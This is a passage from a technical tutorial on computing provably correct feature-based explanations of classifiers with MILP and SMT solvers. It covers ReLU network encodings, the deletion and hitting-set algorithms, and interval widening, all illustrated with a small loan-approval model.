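These equations alone are too permissive. If $x_1 - x_2 = 5$, the correct solution is $h_1 = 5$ and $t_1 = 0$, but $h_1 = 7$ and $t_1 = 2$ also fits. At least one of the two parts has to be zero. Requiring $h_1 t_1 = 0$ would achieve that, but it multiplies two variables. Fischetti and Jo instead add a 0/1 variable per unit and two indicator constraints:

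$$z_1 = 1 \rightarrow h_1 \le 0, \qquad z_1 = 0 \rightarrow t_1 \le 0,$$
$$z_2 = 1 \rightarrow h_2 \le 0, \qquad z_2 = 0 \rightarrow t_2 \le 0.$$

Here $z = 1$ means the unit is off. If the pre-activation is exactly zero, $z$ can take either value, and the output is zero in both cases.

Fischetti and Jo also point out that any input within its bounds extends to a solution of these constraints, and that the network's outputs in that solution are the ones it would compute. The encoding alone never excludes such an input, so if the solver finds no solution, the premise and the negated class must conflict.

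The third encoding replaces the indicator constraints with ordinary inequalities that contain a large constant, which optimisers traditionally call $M$. It needs to know in advance a range $[l, u]$ that contains the pre-activation. In the loan model, $x_1 - x_2$ lies in $[-10, 10]$ and $x_3 - 6$ lies in $[-6, 4]$. In the form that Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use, the two units become

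$$\begin{aligned}
h_1 &\ge x_1 - x_2 & h_2 &\ge x_3 - 6\\
h_1 &\ge 0 & h_2 &\ge 0\\
h_1 &\le x_1 - x_2 + 10(1 - a_1) \qquad & h_2 &\le x_3 - 6 + 6(1 - a_2)\\
h_1 &\le 10\,a_1 & h_2 &\le 4\,a_2
\end{aligned}$$

with $a_1, a_2 \in \{0, 1\}$. This time 1 means "on". If $a_1 = 1$, the first and third lines force $h_1 = x_1 - x_2$, and the fourth only repeats that $h_1$ is at most 10. If $a_1 = 0$, the second and fourth lines force $h_1 = 0$, and the third has no effect because $x_1 - x_2 + 10$ is never negative.

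A range that is too narrow makes the encoding wrong. If the upper bound for the second unit is 1 instead of 4, then $h_2$ cannot exceed 1, and the encoding excludes every applicant with more than seven years of employment. The solver would then "prove" the false rule "if income is at most 2 and debt is at least 2, reject", because the encoding excludes the applicants who break it, such as $(0, 5, 10)$ with a score of 2.

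With valid ranges, all three encodings describe the same network exactly. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) notes that equivalent MILP encodings give the same solution and differ only in solving time. Ignatiev and colleagues chose indicator constraints for their explanations because the solver accepts them directly and they don't require working out good ranges. But *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2019) reports that indicator constraints tend to produce very hard problems, and uses the big-M encoding, with one 0/1 variable per hidden unit. Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) also use the big-M encoding to compute explanations in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*.

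Other common network components fit the same scheme. Convolution, average pooling and the shortcut connections in residual networks are linear, and so is batch normalisation after training. Max pooling, which outputs the largest of several values, needs one 0/1 variable per value to mark which is largest. Convolutional networks can produce surprisingly large formulas because, as Fang and Serra note, a filter with few parameters acts as a separate unit at every position in the image, and each unit needs its own constraints.

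### Why loose ranges slow the solver

A range that is too wide leaves the encoding correct but makes the search longer. A MILP solver starts with a relaxation, a linear program in which each 0/1 variable can take any value between 0 and 1. If the relaxation has no solution, neither does the original problem, and the proof is finished. Otherwise the solver picks a variable with a fractional value, tries 0 and 1 separately, and repeats this for each branch.

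In the relaxation, the third and fourth lines of the big-M encoding allow the output to rise as far as

$$h \le \frac{u\,(g - l)}{u - l}.$$

Consider the rule "if income is at most 3, debt is at least 2 and employment is at most 6 years, reject". It is correct, because $h_1$ is at most 1 and $h_2$ is 0, so the score never exceeds $-1$. To find a counterexample, the solver needs $h_1 + h_2 \ge 2$. The highest value that the relaxation allows for $h_1$ under this premise depends on the range:

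| Range for $x_1 - x_2$ | Highest relaxed $h_1$ |
|---|---|
| $[-10, 1]$, the true range under the premise | 1 |
| $[-10, 10]$, the true range over the whole domain | 5.5 |
| $[-1000, 1000]$ | 500.5 |

With the first range, and the matching range $[-6, 0]$ for the second unit, the relaxation has no solution, so the solver stops. With either of the other ranges, the solver finds an "approval" that no real applicant could get and has to branch. This takes almost no computation for two units, but with $N$ units there may be $2^N$ branches. Very wide ranges also make it harder to decide where to branch. In an example from Fang and Serra, the bound is 1,000 and a unit with output 1 needs its 0/1 variable to be only 0.001, which is little help in deciding whether the unit should be on.

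Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect on a network that classifies handwritten digits, where they checked whether small changes to an image could alter its class. When they replaced each range $[l, u]$ with a symmetric one, $[-M, M]$, where $M$ is the larger of $-l$ and $u$, the average time to solve the main problem rose from 0.08 to 133 seconds. The average number of branches rose from about 2 to 1,279. (Methods for tightening the ranges belong to the section on running time.)

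Even the best range can leave a gap when a unit has several inputs. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) shows that the big-M encoding is not the tightest possible for such units. It is the tightest for a unit with a single input, according to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023). In the loan model, $h_2$ depends only on employment, so its encoding cannot be tightened. But $h_1$ has several inputs, and its relaxation allows an output of 5 at zero income and zero debt, where the true output is 0. Adding the inequalities $h_1 \le x_1$ and $h_1 \le 10 - x_2$, which hold for every applicant, closes this gap.

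In this model, testing a rule for approval only requires solving a linear program, as it does for a linear classifier. Both units raise the score, so the solver looks for a counterexample by making $h_1$ and $h_2$ as small as possible. Only the lower bounds $h \ge g$ and $h \ge 0$ limit how small they can be, and these bounds contain no 0/1 variables.

### The predicted class and its negation

The loan model has a single score, but most classifiers compute one output $o_j$ for each class and predict the class with the largest. The statement "the prediction is class $c$" becomes

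$$\bigwedge_{j \ne c} o_c > o_j, \qquad \text{and its negation is} \qquad \bigvee_{j \ne c} o_c \le o_j.$$

The negation only requires that some rival at least draws level. An SMT solver takes the disjunction as it stands. For a MILP solver, *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* adds a 0/1 selector variable $r_j$ for each rival:

$$\sum_{j \ne c} r_j \ge 1, \qquad r_j = 1 \rightarrow o_c \le o_j.$$

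The first constraint makes the solver select at least one rival, and the second makes every selected rival reach the predicted class's score. The alternative is to run a separate test for each rival, as for tree ensembles.

The choice between $\le$ and $<$ determines whether a tie between two classes counts as a counterexample. The negation above counts every tie as one, so any rule that passes the test is correct no matter how the software breaks ties. But the test may reject a correct rule whose only apparent counterexamples are ties that the predicted class would win.

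The opposite choice is riskier. Kolárik and colleagues write the negation as "some rival is strictly larger", so that a tie never counts as a counterexample. In their own example network, this can produce a false proof. The network has three features between 0 and 4 and computes

$$h_1 = \max(0, 2x_1 + x_3), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x_1 + x_2 - x_3),$$
$$o_1 = h_1 - 4h_2, \qquad o_2 = -h_1 + 4h_2,$$

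and it predicts class 1 if $o_1 \ge o_2$, and otherwise class 2. The instance $(0, 4, 0)$ gets class 2. Now fix $x_1 = x_3 = 0$ and let $x_2$ vary. Then $o_1 = -4x_2$ and $o_2 = 4x_2$, so $o_1$ is never strictly larger, and the test accepts $\{x_1, x_3\}$ as sufficient for class 2. But at $x_2 = 0$ both outputs are zero and the network predicts class 1. The remedy is the same as for forests, a separate tie condition for each rival: $\ge$ if the rival would win a tie against the predicted class, and $>$ if not.

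Networks usually end with a softmax layer, which turns the outputs $o_j$ into probabilities $e^{o_j} / \sum_k e^{o_k}$. Linear arithmetic has no exponentials, but the encoding can leave this layer out because the largest output always gets the largest probability.

This works only for claims about the class. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* stresses that an abductive explanation is correct with respect to the class, not the model's confidence in it. A rule that also guaranteed a probability of at least 0.9 would need a different test. With two classes, the condition is still linear, $o_c - o_k \ge \ln 9 \approx 2.2$. With three or more, it involves a sum of exponentials, so a linear condition can only approximate it. For three classes, a lead of $\ln 18 \approx 2.9$ over each rival guarantees 0.9 but is not always necessary.

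### What linear arithmetic cannot express

The exponential function causes no problem for the encoding when it appears in the last layer, but it does inside the network. Older networks often use sigmoid units, $\sigma(g) = 1/(1 + e^{-g})$, or the similar tanh units, which have no linear segments. GELU, SiLU and Swish, which Fang and Serra list among the activation functions that have become popular in recent years, have none either.

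Products of variables are the other obstacle to encoding a model in linear arithmetic. A ReLU network multiplies activations by weights, but the weights are constants after training, so these products are linear. The attention layers of a transformer multiply quantities that all depend on the input, so their products are nonlinear. Support vector machines can pose a similar problem, since a polynomial kernel multiplies features together and the popular Gaussian kernel takes the exponential of a squared distance.

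A model that linear arithmetic can't express can sometimes be encoded in a richer theory. Nonlinear real arithmetic can express any model that contains only sums and products, and a solver can in principle still decide every question about it, but needs far more computation. Sigmoid and tanh units also require the exponential function. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) proves that verifying networks with these units is decidable if and only if real arithmetic with the exponential function is decidable, which is an open problem. There may therefore be no algorithm for verifying such networks that always gives the right answer.

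*Verisig* (2018) proves that the problem is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, under mild assumptions about the weights. For deeper networks, it proves "$\delta$-decidability", meaning that the problem becomes decidable after every constraint is relaxed by a small amount $\delta$. Relaxing constraints never removes solutions, so if the relaxed problem has none, the rule is proved for the real network. But relaxing can add solutions, so a solution to the relaxed problem might be a true counterexample or might exist only because of the $\delta$.

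### Approximating a curve

The more common approach is to stay in linear arithmetic and enclose each curve between piecewise-linear bounds. The solver may then use any value between the bounds, so the encoding is an over-approximation that includes all of the real unit's behavior and some that the unit cannot produce. Thrun's interval analysis of sigmoid networks is an example of this approach.

Suppose a model approves an applicant when $\sigma(x_1 - 4) + 0.1x_2 \ge 0.9$, with both features between 0 and 10. For the applicant $(8, 5)$, the first feature is sufficient on its own because $\sigma(4) \approx 0.98$. Now suppose the encoding uses very coarse bounds and only requires the sigmoid to lie between 0.88 and 1 for pre-activations of 2 or more ($\sigma(2)$ is just above 0.88). With $x_1$ fixed at 8 and $x_2$ free, the solver sets the sigmoid to 0.88 and $x_2$ to 0, which gives a total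 of 0.88, and reports a counterexample. This counterexample is spurious because the real model gives 0.98 on that input and approves it.

The procedure therefore keeps $x_2$ and returns $\{x_1, x_2\}$, which is sufficient but not minimal. Splitting the bounds at 3, where the sigmoid is above 0.95, makes the result minimal but gives the solver more cases to check. The resulting ranges are still too narrow. With the finer bounds, the solver can prove "if $x_1 \ge 7$, approve", although the rule holds from about 6.2. Near the decision boundary, an over-approximation can fail to prove the prediction even with every feature fixed, as happens with the coarse bounds for the applicant $(8, 0)$.

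The precision lost in real networks depends on the bounds. Tjeng and colleagues compared several over-approximating methods with exact answers for how far all the pixels could change before a digit classifier changed its class. The best distance these methods guaranteed was less than half the true one, even though the networks were small.

Gomes and colleagues used ReLU networks, which have an exact encoding, so they over-approximated only to save time. They first try to show with rough interval bounds that a feature is unnecessary. If that succeeds, they drop the feature, and if it fails, they check it with an exact MILP solver. The explanation can therefore still be minimal. Sigmoid units have no exact linear encoding, so this exact check isn't available for them.

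Replacing the curve with a single approximating line loses correctness as well. A common substitute for the sigmoid is $0.25g + 0.5$, cut off at 0 and 1. In the example above, it would let the solver prove "if $x_1 \ge 5.6$, approve", but the real model rejects the applicant $(6, 0)$, who scores 0.88. As with rounded weights, the proof applies only to the substitute model.

### Choosing a model that fits the logic

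The remaining option is to train and deploy a model that the logic can express exactly, which may only require using ReLU units instead of sigmoids. Fang and Serra, writing about optimisation in general, recommend trying at least a linear regression before training any network. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* mentions the input-convex network as one of two restricted kinds of network that may be simpler to solve. Its output is a convex function of its inputs, as is the score in the loan model.

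The other is the binarised network, in which weights and activations are all $+1$ or $-1$. If its inputs are binary too, it needs no arithmetic on real numbers at all. Take a unit with weights $(+1, -1, +1)$ that outputs $+1$ when the weighted sum of its three inputs is at least 0. Each input contributes $+1$ if its sign agrees with its weight and $-1$ if not, so with $k$ agreements the sum is $2k - 3$, and the unit outputs $+1$ when $k \ge 2$. Writing each $+1$ as "true" and each $-1$ as "false" gives

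$$h \leftrightarrow \text{at least two of } x_1,\ \neg x_2,\ x_3 \text{ are true}.$$

This is the same cardinality constraint as a majority vote among three trees. A SAT solver can therefore handle the whole network exactly, with no need to estimate ranges.

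## Finding a minimal set of sufficient features

Once a classifier has been encoded, a solver can decide whether a given set of features fixes the prediction, but we still have to choose which sets to test. Twenty features have over a million subsets, which is too many to test, but twenty tests are enough to find one minimal sufficient set.

### The deletion algorithm

The standard procedure starts from the whole instance and removes what it can:

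1. Fix every feature at its value in the instance.
2. Free one feature, so that it can take any value in its domain, and ask the solver for an input that matches the features still fixed but gets a different class.
3. If no such input exists, leave the feature free. If the solver finds one, fix the feature again.
4. Go on until every feature has had one test, and return the features that are still fixed.

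For the applicant $(8, 3, 9)$ in the running example, testing income first, then debt, then years employed gives:

| Freed | Still fixed | Counterexample | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $x_2 = 3$, $x_3 = 9$ | none ($h_2 = 3$, so $s \ge 1$) | leave free |
| $x_2$ | $x_3 = 9$ | none ($s \ge 1$ again) | leave free |
| $x_3$ | nothing | $(0, 0, 0)$ with $s = -2$ | fix again |

The result is $\{x_3\}$: nine years of employment secure approval whatever the income and debt. Testing $x_3$ first gives a different result:

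| Freed | Still fixed | Counterexample | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_3$ | $x_1 = 8$, $x_2 = 3$ | none ($h_1 = 5$, so $s \ge 3$) | leave free |
| $x_1$ | $x_2 = 3$ | $(0, 3, 0)$ with $s = -2$ | fix again |
| $x_2$ | $x_1 = 8$ | $(8, 10, 0)$ with $s = -2$ | fix again |

This time the algorithm returns $\{x_1, x_2\}$.

Both sets are sufficient and minimal. The proof uses monotonicity, which means that adding a feature to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, because fewer inputs match the larger set.

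The algorithm starts from the set of all features, which is always sufficient. It leaves a feature free only after the solver has proved that the remaining set is sufficient, so the final set is sufficient too.

The final set $X$ is minimal. Let $i$ be any feature in $X$. When the algorithm tested $i$, the set $W$ of fixed features contained all of $X$, and the solver found a counterexample that agrees with the instance on $W \setminus \{i\}$. This counterexample also agrees with the instance on $X \setminus \{i\}$, so $X \setminus \{i\}$ is not sufficient. Every proper subset of $X$ is contained in some such $X \setminus \{i\}$, so by monotonicity no proper subset of $X$ is sufficient.

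The second half of the proof also shows that one query per feature is enough, because a counterexample that forces the algorithm to keep a feature stays valid when the algorithm later frees other features.

Sufficiency depends only on the solver's "no solution" answers, and minimality depends only on the counterexamples it finds. If the solver runs out of time on a query, the algorithm can therefore keep the feature being tested. The resulting set will still be sufficient, but it may include an unnecessary feature.

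Marques-Silva points out that the algorithm can also start from any sufficient set instead of the full instance. For example, if a heuristic tool such as Anchors proposes a set of features, the solver can check whether the set is sufficient. If it is, the algorithm can then shrink it.

### Why the order matters

The algorithm returns a minimal sufficient set $X$ whenever it tests the features outside $X$ first. It frees all of those features, because $X$ is sufficient without them, and then keeps every feature in $X$, because $X$ is minimal. So each minimal set results from at least one order, and features tested early are the most likely to be freed. In the loan model, the two orders that begin with $x_3$ return $\{x_1, x_2\}$, and the other four return $\{x_3\}$.

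The deletion algorithm therefore always finds a minimal set, but not always a smallest one.

Features that can each be freed while all the others stay fixed cannot always be freed together, so testing them separately does not remove the need for an order. In the loan model, each of the three features passes such a test, but freeing all three allows the applicant $(0, 0, 0)$, whom the model rejects. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) explains that separate tests cannot identify features that can all be freed together, but can safely identify features that must stay fixed, because a feature that can change the prediction on its own belongs to every sufficient set.

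### Sufficient sets as minimal contradictions

The deletion algorithm is much older than its use on classifiers. Marques-Silva traces it to Valiant and mentions a claim that it is implicit in 19th-century writings. People usually use it on inconsistent formulas, to find a few constraints that contradict each other.

In the sufficiency test, the domain, the encoding and the negated class are hard constraints, which always apply. The equations $x_1 = 8$, $x_2 = 3$ and $x_3 = 9$ are soft constraints, which may be dropped. Together, these constraints have no solution because the model approves this applicant. A minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS) is a set of soft constraints that contradicts the hard ones, but no longer does so if any member is removed. The features whose equations are in an MUS therefore form a minimal sufficient set.

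Algorithms for finding MUSes therefore work for classifiers with little change, including a shortcut that saves queries. When there is no solution, many solvers can return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the soft constraints that is already contradictory. The algorithm can then drop every feature outside the core at once. In the first run above, the proof for $x_1$ uses only $x_3 = 9$, which makes $s$ at least 1. If the solver returns that equation as its core, the algorithm drops debt along with income, without a separate query for debt. Cores are not always minimal, so the algorithm must still test the remaining features. The final set depends on which core the solver returns, as well as on the order of the features.

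### Contrastive sets

A sufficient set shows what holds the prediction in place. A contrastive set is a minimal set of features that can change the prediction when only they are altered and all others keep their values. For $(8, 3, 9)$ there are two:

- $\{x_1, x_3\}$, because the model rejects $(0, 3, 0)$.
- $\{x_2, x_3\}$, because the model rejects $(8, 10, 0)$.

Changing any single feature cannot change the prediction, and neither can changing $x_1$ and $x_2$ together, because nine years of employment keep the score at 1 or more. In the terminology of inconsistent formulas, a contrastive set is a minimal correction subset, which is a minimal set of soft constraints whose removal makes the remaining constraints consistent.

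The deletion algorithm also finds contrastive sets if the test is reversed. It starts with all features free and goes through them one at a time, fixing each one only if the remaining free features can still change the prediction.

In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved that the sufficient feature sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive sets, and vice versa. A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set. Their result builds on Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems.

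This holds in the loan model. A set that hits both $\{x_1, x_3\}$ and $\{x_2, x_3\}$ must contain either $x_3$, which is in both, or $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the minimal sets are $\{x_3\}$ and $\{x_1, x_2\}$. Conversely, a set that hits both $\{x_3\}$ and $\{x_1, x_2\}$ must contain $x_3$ and either $x_1$ or $x_2$, which gives back the two contrastive sets.

If a set $X$ misses some contrastive set, then changing only the features in that contrastive set can produce a counterexample that agrees with the instance on $X$, so $X$ is not sufficient. Conversely, if $X$ is not sufficient, it has a counterexample that differs from the instance only on features outside $X$. Those features include a contrastive set, which $X$ misses. So a set is sufficient exactly when it hits every contrastive set, and the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal sets that do so. By a similar argument, the minimal contrastive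 sets are the minimal sets that hit every sufficient set.

The duality can expose mistakes, including one in the 2020 paper. In its example, a decision tree predicts that a user will read an item if it is short and either starts a new thread or comes from a known author, and will skip it otherwise. For a short item by a known author in a new thread, the prediction is "reads", and Ignatiev and colleagues give {length, thread} as the only sufficient set. But the contrastive sets, {length} and {author, thread}, have two minimal hitting sets, {length, thread} and {length, author}. The second is also sufficient, since the tree predicts "reads" for every short item by a known author. It is easy to overlook because the tree tests the author only when the thread is not new.

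It also follows that a feature belongs to some sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some contrastive set. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) calls such a feature relevant and all others irrelevant. For example, debt is irrelevant to the approval of $(8, 6)$ by the ensemble of three trees in the section on forests.

### Listing all the sets

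Running the deletion algorithm in every order would find all the minimal sufficient sets, but ten features can be ordered in 3.6 million ways. *On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers* (2021) gives a better method, which uses the duality and is adapted from an algorithm called MARCO.

The method uses a second, small formula with one variable $p_i$ per feature, true when feature $i$ is fixed. A SAT solver proposes a set of features to fix that satisfies this formula. If the proposed set is sufficient, the deletion algorithm shrinks it to a minimal one, and a new clause requires at least one of its features to be free from now on. If it is not sufficient, the algorithm shrinks the free features to a contrastive set, and a new clause requires at least one of those to be fixed. For the loan applicant, a run could go as follows:

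| Proposed set | Sufficient? | Set found | New clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\emptyset$ | no | contrastive $\{x_2, x_3\}$ | $p_2 \vee p_3$ |
| $\{x_2\}$ | no | contrastive $\{x_1, x_3\}$ | $p_1 \vee p_3$ |
| $\{x_3\}$ | yes | sufficient $\{x_3\}$ | $\neg p_3$ |
| $\{x_1, x_2\}$ | yes | sufficient $\{x_1, x_2\}$ | $\neg p_1 \vee \neg p_2$ |

The four clauses now have no common solution, so the search ends, having found every minimal sufficient set. A missed one would hit every contrastive set on the list and, being minimal, would not contain any sufficient set on the list. It would therefore satisfy all four clauses, so they would still have a solution.

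The number of sets can be the real obstacle. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026), which uses the same kind of search, points out that disjoint sets of one kind lead to exponentially many of the other. Suppose 40 features form 20 separate contrastive pairs. A sufficient set then has to take one feature from each pair, and there are $2^{20}$ ways to do that, more than a million. In such a case it is far cheaper to list the contrastive sets and leave the sufficient ones implicit. (What several explanations of one prediction mean for a reader is a matter for a later section.)

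### Finding a smallest set

A smallest sufficient set can be found without listing every sufficient set. The method in Ignatiev and colleagues' 2018 paper on abduction builds a collection of feature sets, each of which shares at least one feature with every sufficient set. In each round, it computes a smallest hitting set, which is a smallest set of features that includes at least one from each set in the collection, and tests whether it is sufficient. If it is not, the solver returns a counterexample, and the method adds the set of features on which the counterexample and the instance differ to the collection.

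For the loan applicant, the collection starts empty, so the first candidate is the empty set.

1. The empty set fails with $(0, 0, 0)$, which differs from the instance in all three features. Add $\{x_1, x_2, x_3\}$.
2. Try $\{x_1\}$. It fails with $(8, 10, 0)$. Add $\{x_2, x_3\}$.
3. Try $\{x_2\}$. It fails with $(0, 3, 0)$. Add $\{x_1, x_3\}$.
4. The only hitting set with one feature is now $\{x_3\}$. It is sufficient, so the search stops.

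No sufficient set can be smaller than the last candidate, because every sufficient set must hit every set in the collection and the candidate is a smallest set that does. But the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of features, whereas deletion always needs one query per feature.

### The first experiments

The same 2018 paper was the first test of the approach on neural networks. Ignatiev and colleagues used 12 tabular datasets with 9 to 32 features and 164 to 691 instances each. Their networks had a single hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 units and an accuracy of at least 92%. On a laptop, they tried to explain every instance in a dataset within a total of 1,800 seconds, once with a MILP solver (CPLEX) and once with Yices2, the best of four SMT solvers they had tried. Five of the datasets show the range of the results:

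| Dataset (features) | Mean size, minimal | Mean size, smallest | MILP, minimal (s) | SMT, minimal (s) | MILP, smallest (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| voting (16) | 4.56 | 3.46 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| glass (9) | 7.82 | 7.68 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| hepatitis (19) | 11.42 | 9.39 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 2.89 |
| cleve (13) | 8.62 | 7.89 | 0.32 | 3.32 | 5.14 |
| backache (32) | 19.28 | not finished | 0.85 | 5.08 | not finished |

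The minimal sets kept 60.5% of the features on average over the 12 datasets. One instance of the *australian* dataset needed only one of the 14 features, while in most datasets at least one instance needed every feature.

The solver could finish only nine of the datasets. On those nine, the smallest sets kept 52.6% of the features on average and the minimal sets kept 58.2%, a difference of under six percentage points, or between 0.1 and 2 features per instance. Ignatiev and colleagues doubted that this gain was worth the extra time, and their results support that doubt.

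SMT was faster than MILP on average for minimal sets on *voting* and *heart-statlog*, so their claim that MILP consistently outperformed SMT is a bit too strong. MILP's advantage was clearer in the hard cases. Its slowest minimal set on any dataset took 2.75 seconds, while Yices2 needed over a minute for one instance of *cleve* and did not finish *cleveland*.

The paper compares minimal sets for one member of the US Congress, whom the classifiers labelled Republican based on 16 votes. The compilation method of Shih, Choi and Darwiche had found a smallest set of nine votes for a Bayesian network, while the paper's method found minimal sets of three to five votes for four separately trained neural networks. Both methods compute the same kind of set, so the difference comes from the classifiers and is not evidence that one method explains better than the other.

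Images were much harder. For networks that distinguished two handwritten digits, with 784 pixels as features, finding one minimal set with MILP took 53 seconds on average, and the set contained 64% of the pixels, about 500. The SMT solvers did not find any minimal set within an hour, and neither kind of solver found a set of the smallest possible size.

The images also showed how the testing order affects which pixels are kept. Testing from the top left to the bottom right removed the top of the image and kept the bottom. The resulting set is logically correct but gives little idea of why the digit is a 1 or a 3. Ignatiev and colleagues got different sets by first testing the pixels far from the centre, or the dark ones, and suggested choosing the order to suit the user.

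### What later work changed

Later methods mostly keep the deletion algorithm and try to reduce the number of queries or choose a better order. Boumazouza and colleagues describe VeriX+, a 2024 tool for neural networks, as the best earlier compromise between size and time. It frees a batch of features in one query. If there is no counterexample, it removes the batch; otherwise it splits the batch in half and tries again. Removing a batch this way is safe because the query frees all its features together, unlike separate tests of each feature. VeriX+ returns the same set as testing the features one by one in the same order.

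Batches help most when few features have to stay. If only 20 of 784 pixels have to stay, binary search needs roughly 10 queries to locate each one, or about 200 in total. If 500 have to stay, as in the 2018 experiments, most batches fail and the extra queries are wasted. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) therefore starts with batches and later switches permanently to single features. VeriX+ can also use QuickXplain, an older divide-and-conquer algorithm that checks both halves and can return smaller sets, but takes longer.

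Both tools estimate how much the prediction depends on each feature and test the least important features first. *Faster Verified Explanations* scores a feature by the predicted class's worst-case lead over the other classes, while VeriX+ uses only the predicted class's output.

This heuristic can miss the smallest set, as the loan model shows. The score can fall to 1 if only income varies, to 1 if only debt varies, and to 3 if only years employed varies. Employment looks least important, so the algorithm removes it first and ends with $\{x_1, x_2\}$ instead of the smaller $\{x_3\}$. Scores for single features do not show that income and debt can both be removed as long as employment is kept. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) still uses the simple algorithm as a baseline twice, once with a fixed order and once with the least sensitive features first.

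FAME, the method of Boumazouza and colleagues, removes most features without having to choose an order for them. It computes linear bounds on the network's outputs and uses them to calculate the worst-case reduction in the predicted class's lead from freeing each feature. If the reductions for a group of features add up to no more than the available lead, FAME can remove the whole group at once.

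In the linear loan model from the previous section, $f = 2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3 - 4$, the applicant $(8, 3, 9)$ scores 13.5. Freeing income can lower the score by up to 16 points, debt by 7 and employment by 4.5. Debt and employment together can lower it by at most 11.5, which is less than 13.5, so both can be dropped in one step. Income must be kept because 16 exceeds 13.5. With several classes, there is a separate limit on the total reduction for each competing class, and choosing the largest group of features that stays within every limit is a knapsack problem.

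These estimates are exact for a linear model but too high for a neural network, so FAME may keep features that it could have dropped. It therefore repeats the calculation with tighter bounds as the set of free features grows, and then tests the remaining features one at a time. An optional final run of VeriX+ can remove features that are still redundant. Boumazouza and colleagues applied the bound-based part to a residual network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, where exact methods were intractable. The resulting sets are sufficient for inputs close to the original image, but they are minimal only in the sense that no other feature can be proved redundant using the bounds.

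## Widening fixed values into intervals

For the applicant $(8, 3, 9)$, the sufficient feature set $\{x_1, x_2\}$ gives the rule "if income is 8 and debt is 3, approve", which covers 0% of the input space. The model also approves an applicant with income 8.01, but the rule does not apply to that applicant. Widening replaces the exact values with ranges and uses the same solver test as before to check that the rule still holds.

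### The definition, and why the features stay minimal

Let $v$ be the instance, $c$ its prediction and $X$ a sufficient feature set. An interval rule gives each feature $i$ in $X$ a range $[l_i, u_i]$ that contains $v_i$, such that

$$\forall x \in \mathbb{F}: \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in X} l_i \le x_i \le u_i\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(x) = c.$$

Features outside $X$ can take any value in their domains. For a categorical feature, a set of values replaces the range. Izza and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on inflated explanations, describe a model that predicts a risk of accident for a junior driver with a red car. Widening turns "junior and red" into "junior or senior, and red, blue, green or black".

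Widening never makes a feature unnecessary. Suppose we could drop feature $j$ from the widened rule. Then every input whose remaining features lie in their ranges would get class $c$. This includes every input that matches the instance exactly on those features, so $X \setminus \{j\}$ would be sufficient and $X$ would not be minimal.

Therefore, no range can grow to its feature's whole domain, and the deletion algorithm does not need to run again after widening.

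A rule with wide intervals can need more features than the deletion algorithm would keep. Consider the rule "if income is at least 5.5, debt is at most 4.5 and employment is at least 7 years, approve". It is correct because both hidden units output at least 1, and it needs all three conditions. But when features are fixed at the applicant's exact values, employment alone is sufficient.

### Two meanings of "as wide as possible"

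If the rule restricts only income and debt, employment may be zero, and the model is certain to approve only when $x_1 - x_2 \ge 2$. The riskiest applicant in a box has the lowest income and the highest debt it allows, so the box is sufficient exactly when $l_1 - u_2 \ge 2$. The other two bounds can go to the ends of their domains, $u_1 = 10$ and $l_2 = 0$. That leaves a trade-off, because a lower minimum income requires a lower maximum debt:

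| Income | Debt | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| $[5, 10]$ | $[0, 3]$ | 15% |
| $[6, 10]$ | $[0, 4]$ | 16% |
| $[8, 10]$ | $[0, 6]$ | 12% |

None of these boxes can be extended in any direction without letting in a rejected applicant, and the same is true of every other box with $l_1$ between 5 and 8 and $u_2 = l_1 - 2$. Only one of them, the rule from the start of the first section, has the largest coverage. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, in *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles*, call a correct box "maximal" if widening any bound would make it incorrect, and "maximum" if no other correct box is larger.

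The two range widths add up to 8 in every row of the table. Coverage differs because it depends on their product, which is largest when the widths are equal.

The choice of feature set can affect coverage more than the choice of bounds. With $\{x_3\}$, the rule is "if employment is between 8 and 10 years, approve", which covers 20%, more than any box on income and debt.

These percentages give equal weight to all parts of the input space. Izza and colleagues also allow each range to be measured by the share of training data inside it, with these shares multiplied across features. The product is the true share of the data only if the features are independent. If half of all applicants have an income above 5 and half have a debt below 5, the product is 25%. The true share could be 50%, if the same applicants meet both conditions, or 0%, if no applicant meets both.

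### Moving a bound in small steps

The 2024 method of Izza and colleagues starts from a sufficient feature set and widens one feature at a time:

1. Choose an order for the features, and start with each range containing only the instance's value.
2. Take the next feature and test whether its upper bound can move to the end of its domain.
3. If not, raise the bound by a fixed step $\delta$ at a time until the solver finds a counterexample, and then undo the last step.
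4. Do the same downwards for the lower bound.
5. Keep the resulting range and go on to the next feature.

If income is widened first, with $\delta = 1$, a single test extends its upper bound to 10. The lower bound cannot go to 0, so it moves from 8 to 7, 6 and 5. It stops at 5 because the solver finds a counterexample at 4, such as $(4, 3, 0)$. The upper bound on debt then cannot rise above 3, because an applicant with income 5 and any higher debt might be rejected. The result is the 15% box. Widening debt first gives the 12% box instead.

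One pass over the bounds is enough, for the same reason as in the deletion algorithm. A counterexample that stops one bound from widening would still stop it after other ranges grow. Each test covers the whole box, not just its edge, so a step cannot skip a counterexample.

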